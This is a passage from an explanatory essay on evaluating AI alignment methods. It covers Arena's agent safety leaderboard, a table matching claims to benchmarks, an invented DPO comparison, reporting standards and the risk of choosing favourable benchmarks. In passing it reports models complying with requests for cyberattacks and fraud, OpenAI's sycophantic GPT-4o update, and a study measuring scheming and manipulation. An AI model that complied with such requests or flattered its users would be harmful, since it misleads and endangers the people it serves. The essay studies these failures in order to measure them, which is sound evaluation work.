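In December 2026, Arena published a preview of an agent safety leaderboard. The method is described in 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. Arena selected 735 requests from 180,000 real conversations. A model should refuse all of these requests, which cover cyberattacks, fraud and invasion of privacy. Fifteen open-weight models each tried every request five times in an offline environment, and other models graded whether the tested models had helped.

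On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs, ranging from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Repeating a request made compliance more likely. Averaged over the models, 28.8% of requests succeeded at least once in five tries, and for MiniMax's model 68.3% did. If the five tries had been independent and all requests equally likely to succeed, the MiniMax figure would have been about 95%. The model evidently refuses some requests consistently and complies readily with others, so an average compliance rate is a poor guide to how a model handles any one kind of dangerous request.

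Scoring only a model's text would have missed part of the problem, because in 29.5% of cases the model used a tool before refusing. Runs that began with a tool call ended in compliance 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for runs that began with text.

The test doesn't include GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and nobody pressed the models further after a refusal. It has only dangerous requests, so a model that refused everything would also rank first.

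### Matching the tests to the claim

Feuer and colleagues recommend that reviewers require general-purpose benchmarks from anyone who makes broad claims about a method. This leaves open which benchmarks to use. A long list of tests can miss the one that matters, so it makes more sense to start from the claim that researchers want to make and choose tests that could prove it wrong.

| Claim | Kind of test | Current example | Weakness of that test |
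|---|---|---|---|
| People prefer the answers | Blind comparisons by people | Chatbot Arena | Voters miss errors, and small gains take thousands of votes |
| It follows instructions better | Requirements that a program can check | IFEval | An answer can meet a word limit and still be useless |
| It is more truthful | Checks of single claims | Arena's factuality ranking | The automated checker can be wrong, and vague answers give it nothing to check |
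| It is safer | Requests that the model should refuse | Arena's agent safety leaderboard | A model that refuses everything does best |
| It doesn't refuse too much | Harmless requests that look dangerous | A matched set written for the study | The authors decide what counts as harmless |
| It lost no ability | Questions with answer keys, on many subjects | SOS-Bench, LiveBench | Test questions may have leaked into the training data |
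| It works as an agent | Real tasks with tools | Agent Arena | Users can approve work that they haven't checked |
| It holds up in long conversations | Comparisons after several turns | HUMAINE | Its minimum of three turns is still short |
| It works in other languages | Prompts written by speakers of each language | Chatbot Arena battles in that language | Most languages have few votes |

A wider suite should test both safety and over-refusal because the easiest way to improve one is to worsen the other. Suppose that training cuts compliance with dangerous requests from 15% to 5% but raises refusals of similar-looking harmless requests from 5% to 20%. If a service receives 100 of these dangerous requests and 1,000 of the harmless ones, the training prevents 10 harmful answers and causes 150 needless refusals. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad the harmful answers would have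 been.

Long conversations need their own test because some faults appear only over time, as OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update showed. A wider set of scenarios can help find such faults. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) reports on 24 frontier models in 904 scenarios that cover 37 behaviours, including honesty, manipulation and scheming. A language model graded the results, and the researchers checked its grades against human judges. They found one general factor that explains much of the difference between models, so a model that does well on one behaviour tends to do well on others. This doesn't show that training a model on one behaviour will improve the rest.

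Other languages are easy to overlook because AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard 0.1 have only English prompts. A method that trains on English preferences could improve a model's English but leave its Russian unchanged or make it worse. Researchers who test only in English can limit their claims to English.

Few papers need all nine rows. Chat benchmarks are enough for a paper that claims only a gain in judged chat quality, but a paper that says its method "improves alignment" without qualification is making most of the claims in the table.

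### An invented example

Suppose that a team compares a new method with DPO on the same starting model:

| Test | DPO | New method | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 30% | 38% | +8 |
| Arena-Hard | 25% | 27% | +2 |
| IFEval | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| School mathematics, 1,000 problems | 60% | 57% | -3 |
| Average length of answer, in characters | 1,800 | 2,400 | +33% |

The gain on AlpacaEval 2 is more than three standard errors, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain it. The longer answers might explain it, because length control removes only part of a judge's preference for detail. To test this, the team could ask the DPO model for more detail until its answers average 2,400 characters, then score it again. If DPO then reaches 36%, most of the gain came from added detail, which any user can get by asking for it.

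The two-point gain on Arena-Hard could easily be chance. The IFEval result doesn't rule out a real change either, because with 541 prompts, a true gain or loss of two or three points could look like zero.

The team needs the results for each problem to tell whether the loss in mathematics is real. If the new model fails 75 problems that the DPO model solved and solves 45 that the DPO model failed, the net loss is 30 problems, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{75 + 45} \approx 11$. That loss is nearly three standard errors, so the team should take it seriously.

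The team may write:

> Compared with DPO, our method raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 8 points, and its answers were a third longer. We found no clear change on Arena-Hard or IFEval, and accuracy in school mathematics fell by 3 points.

The team's results don't support the claim that the method improves instruction following. Researchers often call AlpacaEval 2 an instruction-following benchmark, but the test that checks whether models follow instructions showed no gain. The results also don't show that people prefer the team's model, since no person compared the answers. The mathematics result contradicts the claim that the method "improves alignment without loss of ability".

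A modest study of 300 blind human comparisons could test whether people agree with AlpacaEval 2's judge. If they do, the new model should win about 59% of comparisons with the DPO model. If it won 150 of the 300, the 95% interval would run from about 44% to 56%, which rules out 59%. People might still slightly prefer either model, but any preference for the new one would be weaker than AlpacaEval 2's result implies.

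### The minimum report

The example would be easier to interpret if the paper gave a few facts that cost little to collect. Any paper that claims a better alignment method should report at least these:

1. How many settings the team tried for each method, which should be the same number for all of them.
2. The average length of answers beside every chat score.
3. The exact version of the judge, and whether its developer also supplied the training labels. At least one judge should come from a developer that had no part in them, because of preference leakage.
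4. The results of at least three training runs per method, each with a different random seed.
5. A 95% interval for the gap between methods on every test, calculated from their results on the same prompts.
6. A blind human sample, in which people see the answers in random order without knowing which model wrote them.

Answer length may explain why two benchmarks rank the same methods differently. In Meng and colleagues' experiments on the instruct version of Mistral 7B, a method called CPO beat SimPO on Arena-Hard, 22.6% to 21.0%, but lost to it on AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled win rate, 23.8% to 32.1%. CPO's answers were on average 50% longer than SimPO's, and Meng and colleagues suggest that Arena-Hard may favour longer answers because its standard score doesn't penalise length. Length figures can also support a method by ruling out padding as the cause of a gain. SimPO raised the length-controlled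 win rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 26.0% to 44.7% while the average answer became slightly shorter, from 1,899 characters to 1,825.

#### Cost

A group that can train an 8-billion-parameter model can afford most of this. Running two methods three times each produces six models, and scoring all six on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard would cost about $180 at 2024 prices. IFEval and tests with answer keys need computing time but no judge. At four minutes each, 300 human comparisons would take 20 hours and cost $500 at $25 an hour. The extra training runs and tuning the competing methods will probably cost more than all the tests together.

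Agent tests are the exception because they can be expensive. On Arena's Coding Index, the median cost per task ranges from $0.01 for GPT-6 Luna at a low setting to $33.11 for Claude Fable 5.2. At those rates, 200 tasks would cost between $2 and more than $6,600. A paper that makes no claim about agents can reasonably skip these tests.

Choosing what to measure remains hard however much developers spend. Lambert (2026) writes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that "hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard", where hill-climbing means raising a chosen score. He adds that raising scores is expensive, but developers know much better how to do it than how to create meaningful benchmarks.

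#### Choosing favourable benchmarks

A wider suite creates its own opportunity for error, because authors can run many tests and feature the ones that went well. Suppose that two methods are equally good and a team compares them on 19 independent tests, as many as SOS-Bench has. Each test has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant lead for the new method. The chance of at least one such lead is

$$1 - 0.975^{19} \approx 38\%$$

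The remedy is to choose the list of benchmarks before training and publish every result on it, including results on benchmarks the team later distrusts. The team can also split the list, using one half to choose its settings and leaving the other half untouched until the method is final. If the gains appear only on the first half, the team has probably tuned its method to those tests.

Open releases let outsiders make the same check. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes a family of models built on Llama 3.1 and comes with the training data, evaluation code and intermediate checkpoints. It also reports efforts to remove test questions from the training data. Anyone can use the checkpoints to measure how each stage of training changed scores on a benchmark the developers never used.

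#### Averages that hide losses

The changes in the invented example average +1.75 points, which looks like a small all-round improvement and hides the loss in mathematics. Averaging PPO's leads over DPO in reasoning, coding, safety and AlpacaEval 2 with its deficit in truthfulness gives about +1.5, which would hide the deficit in the same way. An average also depends on which tests are in it. If the team added a third chat benchmark and the invented method gained 8 points on it, the average would rise from +1.75 to +3 without any change in the model.

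Feuer and colleagues propose a stricter rule, under which one model is better aligned than another only if it does better on knowledge, instruction following and safety. None of their three DPO-trained models meets it, because each lost knowledge. The rule is transparent, but it uses knowledge as a stand-in for honesty, and a model that does well on knowledge can still answer dishonestly. It is also too strict for many purposes. A company that makes a writing assistant might accept a loss of 3 points in school mathematics for answers that its users prefer, while a company that makes a mathematics tutor would not. Both companies could make that decision from a table that lists every change with its interval, but not from the average alone.
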